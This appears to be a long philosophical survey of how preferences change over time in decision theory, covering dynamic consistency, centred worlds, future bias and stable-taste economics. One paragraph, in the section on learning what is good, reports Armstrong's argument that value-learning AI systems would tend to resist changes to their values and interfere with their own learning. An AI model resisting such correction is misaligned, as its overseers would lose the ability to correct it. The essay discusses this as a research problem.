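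Thoma suggests that we might take the brevity of the shift as a sign of confusion. This is fairly weak evidence, since a real change of mind can also be brief. She also grants that the momentary preference is sometimes the more accurate one, as it may be for the woman in labour.

Thoma also describes an intermediate case, in which someone's basic desires support two rankings equally well. If she switches between them, she may end up watching no television, which is worse than watching one episode according to both rankings. This gives her a reason to pick one ranking and stay with it. In *Advice for the Steady* (2017), Thoma generalises this into the view that the core requirements of decision theory bind only people who want stable dispositions to choose.

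### The mother and the coin

A mother has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than just give it to one of them. *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina 1989) made this a standard example in the debate.

A mother would rather toss a coin for a treat than give it directly to her son or her daughter. If only the final allocation counts, this preference makes no sense. Suppose the allocation has a utility of 10 whichever child gets the treat. A toss is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10, the same as giving the treat to either child. Now suppose she tosses the coin and her daughter wins. Her son points out that she can again either give his sister the treat or toss a coin, and that she preferred tossing a moment ago. If she listens to him, she will toss again, and he can repeat the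 argument each time his sister wins.

But she cares about how a child comes to get the treat. Suppose she assigns a utility of 12 to a history in which the winner of a fair toss gets it, 10 to one with no toss, and 7 to one in which she ignores a toss and holds another. Before the toss, tossing is worth 12 to her. After her daughter wins, giving her the treat is still worth 12, while tossing again is worth 7, so she hands it over as planned and tells her son that he has had his chance.

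The economist Peter Hammond defends a rule that seems to support the son. It is called consequentialism, though it is not the moral theory of that name. At each point, the agent should consider only the consequences still ahead of her, and ignore how she got there and what else might have happened, because she can no longer change the past. When the woman with Savage's preferences reaches the choice between $500,000 and the gamble, by Hammond's rule it should not matter to her whether she would otherwise have received nothing or $500,000, because either way that possibility is gone. So she should make the same choice in both cases. If she is also dynamically consistent, she must have planned the same choice in both cases, which rules out Savage's original preferences.

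Machina objects that Hammond's rule begs the question. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) quotes his charge that the rule is "essentially a dynamic version" of the separability that these people reject, and finds the argument compelling. Separability, used in step 2, requires that what one does in one eventuality be valued independently of the others. Someone who thinks the risks she has run still matter will not agree that she should disregard them once they are past.

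A different reply is to accept the rule but include the past in the consequences. If a consequence is a complete history, every consequence still open to the mother contains the toss that her daughter won. She can then follow Hammond's rule, looking only at the consequences ahead, and have no reason to toss again because a second toss would be unfair. The woman with the gamble could try the same defence by saying that ending up with nothing is worse for her if she turned down a certain $500,000. But a theorist who allows every such redescription will find it hard to call anyone inconsistent.

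*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), also by Thoma, responds to critics who claim that people like this woman do badly by their own standards. If she values an uncertain prospect only for the outcomes it might lead to, we can judge her choices by those outcomes. But if her attitude to the prospect is itself one of her ends, Thoma argues, the critics can't show that her choices over time are irrational.

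### Expecting to want something else

Leyla can also predict on Thursday how much she will want to hike on Friday. There is a 0.6 probability that hiking will be worth 9 to her and a 0.4 probability that it will be worth 2. Her expected future value for hiking is therefore 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.2, which is just what hiking is worth to her on Thursday. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory*, proposes this match as a principle, Desire Reflection:

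Des₁(X) = E₁(Des₂(X)).

Des₁ and Des₂ measure how desirable X is to her now and later, and E₁ is her present expectation. Rosa violates the principle because on day 0 she wants the larger reward but knows that on day 10 she will want the smaller one more. The principle allows foreseeable changes of taste. Arntzenius says in a note that we may prefer bananas today and know that we will prefer oranges tomorrow, but we may not prefer a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning we will prefer an orange for that lunch.

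He relies only on a weaker version, which forbids violations that arise merely from conditionalising on new evidence. To support it, he asks us to imagine a friend who has our utilities and started with our credences, but has since learned more. She may tell us what to do, but not what she has learned. We should surely take her advice, and our future self is in the same position as this friend if she has only learned more.

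Whether someone satisfies the weaker version depends on how she calculates expected utility. Evidential decision theorists weight each history w by P(w | A), its probability given option A, even when A is a sign of w but does not help cause it. Causal decision theorists consider what A would cause.

Arntzenius compares them using the original form of Newcomb's problem, in which Mary can't see into the large box. The predictor, again right nine times in ten, has put $10 in it only if he expected her to take it alone. If Mary is an evidential decision theorist, taking the large box alone is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and taking both is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2. She types her choice into a computer, and before anyone acts on it, she sees what is in the large box. By then she is no longer certain what she typed. If the large box is empty, taking both is worth 1 and taking it alone is worth 0. If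 it is full, taking both is worth 11 and taking it alone is worth 10. Whatever she sees, she will wish she had asked for both, and she knows this when she types. Her utilities for the sums of money don't change. She violates the principle because her choice is evidence about what she will see.

If Mary is a causal decision theorist with a credence of k that the large box is full, taking it alone is worth 10k and taking both is worth 10k + 1. When she looks, k will change to 1 or 0. Her present expectation of its new value is k, so she expects each option's value after she looks to equal, on average, its value now. Arntzenius shows that this holds for David Lewis's causal theory if each act, together with each causal situation the agent might be in, fixes a single outcome. If some outcomes are a matter of chance, it still holds for anything she could learn before she acts. It also holds for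 James Joyce's causal theory, provided that new information does not change how she works out what would happen if she acted differently.

Savage's theory also satisfies the principle, but only because his probabilities do not depend on the act, and an agent who chooses her states badly can still choose the wrong act. In Arntzenius's example, Harry is 90 per cent sure that the Yankees will beat the Red Sox. He can bet on the Yankees, to win $1 or lose $2, or on the Red Sox, to win $2 or lose $1. If his states are "I win my bet" and "I lose my bet", the Red Sox bet is better by $1 in each, so he will choose it and probably lose.

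Schwarz doubts that rationality requires the principle, at least if desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be. In *Desire Reflection*, he describes a lottery in which a $1 ticket gives Mary a 50 per cent chance of $1,000, while without one she has only a 0.0001 chance, through a clerical error. She should obviously buy the ticket. Later, when she has forgotten whether she bought it, she hears whether she won. Either way, it would be better news that she hadn't bought it, because she would have $1,000 instead of $999 if she won and would have saved a dollar if she lost. So she can be certain that she will hope she didn't buy it. If she won and asked instead what would have happened without the ticket, she would be very glad to have bought it.

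In the later *Preference Reflection*, Schwarz accepts a principle about which option is more worth choosing. If you would prefer A to B given every possible answer to some question, you should prefer A to B now. Otherwise, you might choose B, hear the answer, and then pay to switch to A. Evidential decision theorists must reject this because of Newcomb's problem. One of them, Arif Ahmed, offers a counterexample. You are about to go into battle and can spend your money on armour or on drink. You want the armour, because it would greatly improve your chance of survival. Then a time-traveller offers to tell you whether you will survive. Ahmed argues that you would prefer the drink whatever the answer, because armour is a waste of money if you will die and you don't need it if you will survive. Schwarz disagrees, because if you hear that you will die and then decide against armour, you should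 expect to die from a blow that it might have stopped, and you can hardly be content with that decision.

A causal decision theorist can still abandon her plan when the news is about her own decision. Arntzenius discusses an example from Andy Egan, in which Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing has a utility of 10 if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing has a utility of 0. His credence that he is a psychopath starts at 0.01, so the expected utility of pressing is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. But he thinks that nearly everyone who would press the button is a psychopath. Once he is sure he will press it, his credence rises to 0.9, and the expected utility of pressing falls to 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 100 = −89. If he then becomes sure that he won't press it, his credence drops to zero and he again wants to press it.

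Arntzenius proposes that Johnny change his mind gradually until he has no reason to change it further. He reaches that point when his credence that he will press the button is about 0.1 and his credence that he is a psychopath is 1/11, which makes pressing and not pressing both worth 0. Arntzenius admits that this is an odd view of decision theory, since it specifies how confident Johnny should be that he will press the button but not whether he should press it.

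## Can a ranking of histories capture what we care about now?

Rosa abandoned her plan because she cared how far off a reward was, and that depends on what day it is. A complete history includes every day but doesn't specify which one is today.

"Greta puts her bin out every Friday" is true in some histories and false in others, so it picks out a set of histories. "It is Friday now" doesn't do this on its own. Any history that lasts a week contains both a Friday and a Tuesday, so we can't say whether the claim is true in that history until we choose a moment in it. If we let "now" stand for a particular moment, such as noon on 9 October 2026, the claim becomes that this moment falls on a Friday. That is true in every history that uses our calendar, so it doesn't distinguish between those histories.

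### Not knowing what day it is

Suppose Greta has been ill in bed and has lost track of the days. The council empties the bins on Fridays. Having her bin emptied is worth 5 to her, and going out in the cold is worth −1. If her credence that it is Friday is f, taking the bin out is worth 5f − 1, so she should take it out if f is above 0.2. When a neighbour tells her it is Friday, the value rises to 4.

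This is consistent with a fixed ranking of histories. Greta has always preferred histories in which the bin is on the street on a Friday. She needs to know what day it is only to work out whether her action would bring about one of those histories, so the neighbour has told her something about how to get what she already preferred.

One appealing view is that preferences should concern only histories, because people can affect only how the world's history goes. Greta can affect whether her bin is out on Fridays, but she can't make it Friday. The same is true of other people, and of Greta at other times, since they all act on the same world. On this view, she needs beliefs about where she is in history in order to act, but has no use for preferences about it.

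### The two gods

Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, argues that people do have such preferences. He begins with a case about knowledge, in which two gods know every proposition that is true of their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is, perhaps because both have an equally perfect view of every part of the world and can't tell where they are viewing it from. If one of them found out, he would know more, but there is no further proposition for him to learn.

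Some philosophers would reply that there are two worlds, exactly alike except that the gods have changed places, and that a god who doesn't know which god he is doesn't know which of these worlds is actual. Lewis answers that even if we told him which world is actual, he still wouldn't know which of its two mountains he lives on.

People can be in a similar position to the gods. Lewis describes an insomniac who knows that he lies awake for the whole night of 13 to 14 February 1978. At 3.49 a.m. he wonders what time it is. He could know everything about that night, including what he is thinking at 3.49, and still wonder what time it is now.

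Desires can be like this too. Lewis's gods see that their world is very good and want exactly that world to be actual, but neither cares which god he is. If one of them wanted to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would have an extra desire. But we couldn't represent that desire by changing his ranking of histories, because the history is the same whichever god he is.

The difference can also affect a decision. Lewis borrows from the philosopher John Perry the case of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in a library. Lingens has worked out that he is one of two lost amnesiacs, one at Stanford who has to go downstairs to get out and one at Harvard who has to go up. If getting out is worth 1 to him and his credence that he is at Stanford is c, going down is worth c and going up is worth 1 − c. In a world where both men go down, the man at Stanford escapes and the man at Harvard doesn't, so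 Lingens can't say whether he likes that world until he knows which man he would be.

### Centred worlds

We can represent such preferences by marking in each history who the agent is and what time it is for them. A centred world is a triple (w, t, i), in which w is a history, t is a time in it, and i is an individual who exists in w at t. Schwarz, in *Austin and Chalmers on two tubes cases*, calls such triples a popular choice, although he prefers to speak of maximally specific properties, or ways a thing might be. Lewis, who also prefers properties, traces centred worlds to W.V. Quine, who used a world with a marked point in space and time to describe what a cat running from a dog wants. There may be many cats, and this cat wants to be the one on the roof.

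"It is Friday now" is the set of centred worlds (w, t, i) in which t falls on a Friday in w. An ordinary proposition such as "it rains in Leeds on 9 October 2026" is also a set of centred worlds, but whether a centred world belongs to it depends only on the history w, not on the time t or the person i.

Utilities now belong to centred worlds, so the expected utility of an option A is

U(A) = Σ P(w, t, i | A) × u(w, t, i), summing over all centred worlds.

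Lewis says very little else in decision theory has to change. A ranking of histories is the special case in which u(w, t, i) depends only on w.

Philosophers still disagree about whether Lewis's cases involve beliefs whose objects can't be ordinary propositions. Robert Stalnaker argued that ordinary propositions are enough, and some sceptics think that "I" and "now" raise no problem that names and descriptions don't raise already. Whoever is right, describing how a person's preferences change as time passes requires some way to keep track of the time.

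### "Thank goodness that's over"

Arthur Prior drew attention to these preferences in 1959 with the remark "Thank goodness that's over", which someone might make when a headache ends. She isn't glad that the headache ends before 11 p.m. on a certain date, because she could have known that the day before, and it would have been no comfort while her head still hurt.

In Lewis's own version, he is partway through reading graduate school applications and knows that he will finish next Wednesday. That evening he will sit by the fire and be content. He already knows that his world is one in which the work ends on Wednesday, but he is not content yet. He wants to be at a time after it ends.

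A case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* turns this relief into a preference between two histories. A patient wakes in hospital, unable to remember the previous day. The operation he came for is safe but very painful, and doctors make patients forget it afterwards. The nurse knows that he either had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation later today, but she has to check which. While she is away, he hopes that he has already suffered through the ten-hour one.

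Most people asked in advance would choose one hour of pain over ten. We can describe a person who has both preferences with a simple formula. Suppose that, at time t in history w, there are F hours of pain ahead of him and B hours behind him, and that

u(w, t) = −F − kB,

where k is the weight he gives to past pain, compared with 1 for future pain. The table uses a k of 0.05, and supposes that the long operation would be on Monday and the short one on Tuesday afternoon.

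| When he compares them | Ten hours on Monday | One hour on Tuesday | He prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | −10 | −1 | One hour |
| Tuesday morning | −0.5 | −1 | Ten hours |
| Wednesday | −0.5 | −0.05 | One hour |

He reverses his preference twice, although the formula stays the same and he has learned nothing new about what either history contains. On Tuesday morning he prefers the longer operation whenever k is below 0.1.

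We can't capture his preference in terms of dates by saying that he gives little weight to pain before 9 a.m. on Tuesday. That would be a fixed ranking of histories, but it would imply that on Sunday he hopes for ten hours of pain on Monday, which he doesn't.

The argument that news about means doesn't change a ranking of histories assumed that a history settles every fact, but a history doesn't settle what time it is now. We can repair the argument by replacing "history" with "centred world" throughout, because a centred world does settle the time. News about means then doesn't change the patient's ranking of centred worlds either. But his centre changes as time passes. On Sunday he compares two centred worlds whose time is Sunday, on Tuesday he compares two whose time is Tuesday, and the same formula favours a different operation on each day.

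A ranking of histories can support the same choices every day, but it can't express the patient's hope on Tuesday morning. We can express that hope by ranking centred worlds instead, but then the patient will disagree with himself from one day to the next. Two people can disagree in the same way. If two brothers each care only about their own pleasure, the formula "the more pleasure for me, the better" describes both, yet they want different histories.

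### Discounting by tense

Philosophers call the patient's preference a bias towards the future. Rosa's is a different kind, which Parfit (1984) calls the bias towards the near. In *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?*, Callender (2022) points out that both depend on when "now" is, and he calls such preferences tensed. Wanting something to happen a year from now is tensed, unlike wanting it to happen in 2027.

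According to Callender, the economists' standard model can't represent the patient's change of heart as a change in utility, because utility in that model can depend on the calendar date but not on whether that date is past or future. In Strotz's example, the birthday champagne has the same utility whether the birthday is past or still to come.

The model's discount function makes matters worse. Suppose someone multiplies a pain's badness by 0.9 for each day of delay. If we apply the same rule to the past, we divide by 0.9 for each day that has gone by, so a pain ten days ago counts nearly three times as much as the same pain today. She should then be more upset about a toothache she had ten days ago than about an equally painful one she has now.

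We could instead have her multiply each pain by 0.9 for every day between it and the present, whether it is past or future. On day 0, a pain of 10 on day 10 then seems worse to her than a pain of 10.5 on day 11, because their discounted values are 3.5 and 3.3. On day 21, when both are over, the values are 3.1 and 3.7, so the second pain seems worse. Callender concludes that nobody can discount the past and be consistent over time, because the weights have to change as the present moves.

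Callender connects this with temporal neutrality, the view that the timing of goods and harms in a life matters only insofar as it contributes to the value of that life. A temporally neutral person may still prefer a life that goes from rags to riches to one that goes from riches to rags, even if both contain the same amounts of each. But her preferences can't depend on which part of the life she has reached. This is very close to a fixed ranking of histories, which can include preferences about the shape of a life but none about one's present place in it. Callender leaves open whether rationality requires neutrality.

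### How strong is the bias?

Philosophers relied on their own reactions to Parfit's case for more than twenty years before psychologists tested them. The earliest experiment Callender knows of is by Eugene Caruso, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2008). They asked people what fair pay would be for five hours of dull data entry. People who imagined doing the work a month from now asked for about twice as much as people who imagined having done it a month ago.

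Ruth Lee and colleagues (2020) found that when the amounts were equal, adults and children aged seven or over preferred pain to be in the past and pleasure to be in the future. But most of them gave up this preference as soon as there was more pain in the past than in the future. They seem to differ from Parfit's patient, who would prefer past pain even if there were ten times as much of it. In a University of Chicago dissertation, Wheeler reports that people will accept additional pain in the past to avoid pain in the future. These findings don't contradict each other outright, since people may accept a little extra past pain but not ten times as much, or may answer differently when the question is put differently. Still, it would be unwise to assume that nearly everyone agrees with Parfit's patient.

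Wheeler also found that people prefer other people's pain to be in the past. Philosophers have often supposed that we have this preference only about our own pain, and some defenders of the bias have tried to explain why we don't extend it to others. If Wheeler is right, the difference they tried to explain may be smaller than they thought.

Memory complicates these comparisons. People can enjoy remembering a good holiday for years, so someone who prefers a past holiday to a future one may be counting the memories, and may still discount the holiday itself. Shardlow, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied this possibility in an experiment in *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory*. Parfit avoids the problem by having his patient forget the operation.

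### Is the bias irrational?

A money pump is a series of trades, each of which an agent is willing to make, that leaves her with less than she started with and nothing in return. Dougherty (2011) argues in *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass* that someone who is both biased towards the future and averse to risk will fall into a similar trap, taking a series of pills that leaves her with more pain and no benefit.

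Suppose a coin toss decides which of two courses of treatment Vera gets, but nobody tells her the result. The early course involves four hours of pain on Tuesday and one on Thursday. The late course involves no pain on Tuesday and three hours on Thursday. On Wednesday she won't remember whether she was in pain the day before. On Monday, a doctor offers her a pill that takes 29 minutes off Thursday's pain if she is on the early course and adds 30 minutes if she is on the late one. On Wednesday he offers her another pill, which does the reverse.

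| | Early course | Late course |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday's pain | 4 h | None |
| Thursday's pain with no pills | 1 h | 3 h |
| Thursday's pain after Monday's pill | 31 min | 3 h 30 min |
| Thursday's pain after both pills | 1 h 1 min | 3 h 1 min |

Vera is risk-averse, so she will accept slightly more pain on average to make the worst case less bad. Suppose a prospect of x hours of pain has a badness of x² for her. On Monday all the pain is in the future, and the early course is the worse one. The pill reduces her expected badness from 17 to 16.3, so she takes it. By Wednesday she no longer cares about any pain she had on Tuesday, and the late course is now the worse one. Wednesday's pill reduces the expected badness of the remaining pain from 6.3 to 5.1, so she takes that too. Whichever course she is on, taking the two pills has given her an extra minute of pain.

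Foreseeing this won't help her. On Monday she can work out that she will take Wednesday's pill whatever she does now. By her Monday judgment, taking only Wednesday's pill has an expected badness of 18.3 and taking both has 17.1, so she still takes the first pill. She would rather take neither, which has an expected badness of 17, but she would have to bind herself in advance, like Rosa.

Vera would escape the trap if she lacked either trait. If she cared only about the average amount of pain, she would refuse Monday's pill, which adds half a minute on average. If she still counted Tuesday's pain on Wednesday, she would refuse the second pill, because it would raise her expected badness from 16.3 to 17.1. We can't learn from the trap alone which trait is at fault. Dougherty finds this puzzling, because each seems permissible by itself. *Can we turn people into pain pumps?* (2023), which assesses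 his argument, accepts that the combination is rationally impermissible. But people who buy insurance are averse to risk in much the same way, and if we had to call one of Vera's traits irrational, her bias toward the future would be the better candidate, because it makes her undo on Wednesday what she did on Monday.

Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan (2015) criticise the bias in another way, by appealing to the wish to avoid regret. Suppose Vera can have the same dinner on Friday or on Saturday. If she chooses Friday, then on Saturday morning the dinner will be behind her and she will wish she had chosen Saturday. She will have no such regret if she chooses Saturday. So if she wants to avoid regret, she should choose Saturday, and by the same reasoning she should put off every pleasure as long as she safely can. A defender of the bias could reply that Vera has no reason to plan around a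 predictable regret that reveals no mistake in her choice.

Those who think the bias is permissible can also appeal to Hume's view of preferences. On that view, no preference is contrary to reason by itself, so the patient's hope on Tuesday morning isn't either. He also doesn't contradict himself by hoping for something else on Sunday, just as the two selfish brothers don't contradict each other. The brothers may also end up worse off than if they had cooperated, though neither is irrational. But they have separate lives, whereas Vera herself bears all the harm from both pills, and it is natural to ask why a pain should matter less to her just because it is over. Callender reports that Parfit tried to justify the bias by appealing to the nature of time and found this very difficult.

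### Relief without a choice

The patient's hope may not be a preference in the sense that matters to decision theory. The blog post *Preferring Pains to be Past* (2007) argues that if we can't affect the past, it is hard to see how a preference for past pain differs from mere relief on hearing that a painful operation is over. No genuinely possible choice would reveal the preference. We would have to imagine a choice involving something like time travel or divine intervention.

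Dougherty (2015), in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, thinks that cases of uncertainty show that we do have these preferences. In his example, which is much like Parfit's, a patient has amnesia and a nurse has mixed up the hospital records. But the patient only waits for the nurse, so we could equally well say that he will be relieved by one answer and dismayed by the other.

Vera's pills are better evidence, because she makes a choice on Wednesday that she wouldn't make if she gave Tuesday's pain its full weight. In Callender's more ordinary example, someone who discounts the past may accept less for a service she has already provided than for one she has yet to provide. The pay that people proposed for data entry suggests this too. So the bias can influence what people do, even though nobody can change the past.

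Vera could still decide not to let it. If the nurse tells her on Wednesday that she is on the early course, she can be glad that the worst is over. But until she knows, she can choose between pills by adding up the pain of both days, as she did on Monday. Her choices would then follow a fixed ranking of histories, while her feelings could change with the date. By that ranking, she should refuse Wednesday's pill. She may find this hard to accept at the time, because the pill would improve everything still ahead of her, and her only reason to refuse it is four hours of pain that are either over or never happened.

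## Can new information or experience change what we fundamentally prefer?

Vera feels differently about Tuesday's pain on Monday than on Wednesday, but the same formula describes her preferences on both days. Other changes seem to go deeper. A woman who loved noisy parties at twenty may find them dull at fifty, although she always knew what they were like. Learning more about how to bring about an outcome gives people no reason to rank histories differently, but their tastes may still change.

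It is often hard to tell whether someone's tastes have changed, because we can usually find a change in her circumstances or beliefs that would also explain what she does. Some economists think we should always look for such a change.

### The case for stable tastes

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, propose treating tastes as stable over time and much the same in everyone. They defend this assumption as a method because it makes economists keep looking for differences in prices and incomes to explain people's behaviour, instead of giving up on an explanation and saying that tastes have changed.

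The main assumption in Stigler and Becker's "De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum" is that people ultimately want things they produce with their own time and skill from the goods they buy, rather than the goods themselves. Someone who listens to a lot of good music gets better at appreciating it, so each hour of listening gives him more appreciation. He then consumes more appreciation because it takes him less time to produce, not because he has come to like it more.

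Heroin, by contrast, becomes less effective with use. Stigler and Becker suppose that a user wants euphoria, and that the more euphoria he has had, the more heroin he needs to produce the same amount. Say one dose at first produces one unit of euphoria, and he takes ten doses a month. A year later, each unit requires two doses. If he wants euphoria so much that he cuts back only to eight units, he now takes sixteen doses a month. He is using more heroin and getting less euphoria, but he values euphoria as he always did. If he had cut back to four units, he would be taking eight doses, fewer than when he started.

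"De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum" explains fashion by a desire for social distinction. A jacket that set its owner apart ten years ago no longer does once everyone has one, so he buys something else to satisfy the same desire. This would explain why there are fashions in clothes but not in car pistons, which nobody sees, and why fashions change faster in furniture than in houses, which are expensive to replace.

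A ranking of histories can accommodate all this. Mia might value a third night by the sea less than the first, and the heroin user can likewise value a dose according to how many he has already had. His ranking of whole sequences of doses does not have to change.

Stigler and Becker admit that their thesis cannot be proved directly, and ask us to judge it by its usefulness. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) object in *Preference Change* that a model with stable tastes can fit someone's behaviour without describing that person correctly, since models with changing tastes may fit it too. Stigler and Becker also had to add an unobserved commodity, euphoria, and an assumption about how strongly people want it. Bradley complains that such additions can be as arbitrary as the changes of taste they replace.

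Heroin also gives us a positive reason to think that tastes change. Strohmaier and Messerli take preferences to be mental states that depend on the brain, and heroin alters the brain, so it would be surprising if the drug never altered anyone's fundamental preferences. They say the same of brain damage and of healthy changes such as growing up and pregnancy. This argument won't persuade someone who thinks that a preference is only a pattern in people's choices. Strohmaier and Messerli also grant Stigler and Becker that it is too easy to invoke a new taste whenever behaviour is puzzling. Someone who explained changes in fashion that way might never have considered that people use fashion for social distinction.

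We could try to settle a particular case by asking someone to rank the same complete histories at different times. Suppose that at twenty a man ranks a life of worsening addiction below a life without heroin, and at thirty he ranks it above. Each history already specifies how much heroin he takes and how much euphoria it gives him, so a change in how much he needs for the same euphoria can't explain the reversal. Behaviour can also be evidence. On Stigler and Becker's account, someone who takes heroin after correctly foreseeing the consequences is better off than if others had prevented him. That doesn't fit an addict who knows exactly what will happen and pays a clinic to lock him in. Like Rosa, who would pay to make herself wait, he seems to expect that he will soon rank the same histories differently.

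### Preferences that nothing we learn could change

The economist Ken Binmore holds that preferences should be independent of beliefs and of judgements about what is feasible. He calls this the Aesop principle, presumably after the fox who decides the grapes he can't reach are sour. According to Bradley, Binmore considers a preference intrinsic if nothing we could learn would change it. Bradley doubts that anyone has such preferences. One of his examples was wealth, and he thinks even a preference for chocolate over strawberry ice cream depends on beliefs.

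Bradley's examples are all brief descriptions that leave a lot open, as "wealth" did for Ines. So he may be right about everything people ordinarily say they want, but a preference between complete histories could still be intrinsic, as long as we count only changes in preference that new information gives someone grounds for.

Strohmaier and Messerli reply that they need only fundamental preferences, not intrinsic ones. Bradley might mean that there are no fundamental preferences either, because every preference rests on some other preference and belief. In that case, they point out, anyone who kept asking why she prefers something would either go on for ever or come back to where she started. She can't go on for ever, because a human mind can't store infinitely many preferences, and circular reasoning justifies nothing. Suppose someone says that she wants a career in philosophy rather than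 finance because she prefers thought to money, and that she prefers thought to money because she wants a career in philosophy. She has given no reason for either preference.

People also seem to reach a point where they can give no further reason for a preference. Strohmaier and Messerli give the example of Rory, who prefers the smell of old books to Chanel No. 5. Reading a second-hand copy of *Pippi Longstocking* as a child may have caused this preference, but she likes the smell for its own sake.

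A fundamental preference in this sense can change when someone learns something. Strohmaier and Messerli describe an outgoing person who loses his taste for social events after a letter tells him that someone he loved has died. If that person had given all the best parties, the letter would also be a reason to expect less from parties, and the change would be an ordinary change in a derived preference. But if the letter has no bearing on how good parties will be, it has changed what he prefers without giving him grounds for the new preference.

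The argument about histories allows for this, because it concerned only grounds. But if Invariance is meant to describe how people's rankings actually behave, the letter may be a counterexample. To find out, we have to compare two histories that both include the death, one in which he goes on seeing people and one in which he stays at home. Perhaps he would always have ranked staying at home higher, because he wouldn't enjoy company while grieving. If so, he learned from the letter what sort of history he was in, and his ranking is the same as before. It has changed only if he used to think it better to go on seeing people after such a loss and now thinks it worse. He may not be able to tell us whether it has, since few people consider such histories before they have to.

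### Learning what is good

Tom, who wondered whether to look after his dead aunt's roses, reversed his ranking without learning any ordinary fact. His behaviour is consistent with his having acquired either a new belief, if we follow Lewis and put facts about what matters into each history, or a new preference, if we leave such facts out.

Suppose he knows in advance that a week's thought will settle the matter one way or the other. The descriptions differ on whether he should want that week.

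Suppose first that there is something to learn. As before, keeping the promise is worth 3 if such promises matter and −2 if they don't, breaking it is worth 0, and his credence that they matter is 0.6. If he decides at once, he will keep the promise, which has an expected value of 1. If he thinks first, he will keep it only if such promises matter, which has an expected value of 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.8.

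Now suppose there is nothing to learn. Keeping the promise is worth 1 to him, and a week of brooding has a 0.6 probability of raising that value to 3 and a 0.4 probability of lowering it to −2. If it falls to −2, he will break the promise, which is worth 0 by his present ranking. So brooding first is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 by that ranking.

| | Deciding at once | Thinking first |
|---|---|---|
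| He would learn what matters | 1 | 1.8 |
| His preferences would change | 1 | 0.6 |

He would be equally likely to keep the promise in either case, but he should welcome the week if he would be learning and avoid it if he wouldn't. We can therefore find out which description someone accepts by asking whether she wants the chance to change her mind.

*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) discusses this problem for AI systems that are supposed to learn their values. Such a system needs some motivation to start with, because otherwise it would do nothing, including learn. But most initial motivations would lead it to resist any further change in its values, and if it learns while it works, it has plenty of opportunity to interfere with the learning. If Tom wants to do whatever matters, he has no reason to resist, because thinking will help him do it.

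This solution requires that there be a fact to learn, which is fairly plausible for promises but much less so for ice cream. We could still say that someone who stops liking strawberry has learned a fact about its value. But Dietrich and List, in a passage quoted by Strohmaier and Messerli, object that if we describe every change of preference as learning, we have to credit people with beliefs and preferences about far more possibilities than they plausibly consider.

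Arntzenius's weaker principle also limits which changes can count as learning. It implies that someone who will only learn more can't expect her valuation to rise or fall on average. If Tom is already certain that he will think less of the promise next week, and thinks this is because he will know better, he ought to think less of it now. But this test doesn't detect every change of taste. In both versions of Tom's case, he expects the promise's later value to him to average 1, which is its value to him now.

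### New experiences

Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, describes spending a long time deciding whether to adopt a child. His present values might favour remaining child-free, while the values he would have as a parent might favour adopting. Pettigrew summarises the philosopher L. A. Paul as calling an experience personally transformative if it changes our values.

Parenthood could change someone's mind in two ways. Suppose Carla has always wanted close companionship, and after adopting a child she finds far more of it than she expected. She has learned what parenthood is like for her, and we can represent this by including in each history how she would experience it. Heifetz and Minelli (2015) point out in *Aspiration Traps* that the standard theory easily accommodates learning about one's own preferences. Now suppose instead that Carla has always prized solitude, knew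 before adopting that she would lose it, and after a year no longer misses it. She was right about what would happen, but she now ranks a history without solitude higher than she did.

The histories can also include this change. Before she decides, Carla can consider a history in which she adopts a child and stops caring about solitude. She might rank it high because she will be content, or low because contentment acquired this way seems to her no better than contentment from a sedative. Either way, her present ranking takes the change into account. But if she later ranks the same history differently, her preferences over histories have still changed, even though she foresaw it.

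An experiment in *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2019) shows what we should expect if people have fixed tastes but must discover them by trying things. One of the researchers had assumed for years that celeriac was nasty, but liked it when she finally ate some. The researchers wanted to know which things people would never try.

They recruited 646 people online to shop for food over 10 or 20 rounds, with enough money for three or six units in each round. Bread was always available and worth 65 points a unit. Ten invented fruits each appeared in a quarter or half of the rounds and had a fixed value for each participant, between 50 and 80 points a unit. Participants saw only a rough estimate of a fruit's value until they bought a unit, when the software showed them the true value. They earned a dollar for every 1,000 points.

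Trying a fruit can be worthwhile even if it looks worse than bread. Suppose bread is worth 65 points and the fruit seems equally likely to be worth 50 or 70. The first unit of fruit is worth 5 points less than bread on average. But if the fruit turns out to be worth 70, one gains 5 points on every later unit by buying it instead of bread. That is an average gain of 2.5 points per later unit, so the fruit is worth trying if one expects to be able to buy more than two later units. Someone with a short life or little money should therefore try less, and the participants did. Of those with 10 rounds, 15.9 per cent tried everything, compared with 50.2 per cent of those with 20.

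Participants sometimes reversed their earlier choices, as if their tastes had changed, but did so less and less after the first few rounds. Discovery didn't explain all of these reversals. In 21 per cent of choices, participants knowingly took an item worth less than another on offer, usually by a small amount. By the end, most had stopped experimenting, and about 86 per cent of those with 20 rounds tried nothing new in the last three. But they still undervalued the fruits they hadn't tried, by about 15 points on average. They bought the fruits they overestimated and learned their real value, but avoided the ones they underestimated, so those mistakes were never corrected.

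So someone can reverse her choices while her preferences stay the same, and she can also settle into steady habits without knowing what she would like best. Delaney and colleagues can say this about their participants because they assigned the values themselves. Nobody assigned the real shopper a value for celeriac, so we can't tell from her enjoyment whether she would have liked it all along or her tastes changed.

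### Being glad afterwards

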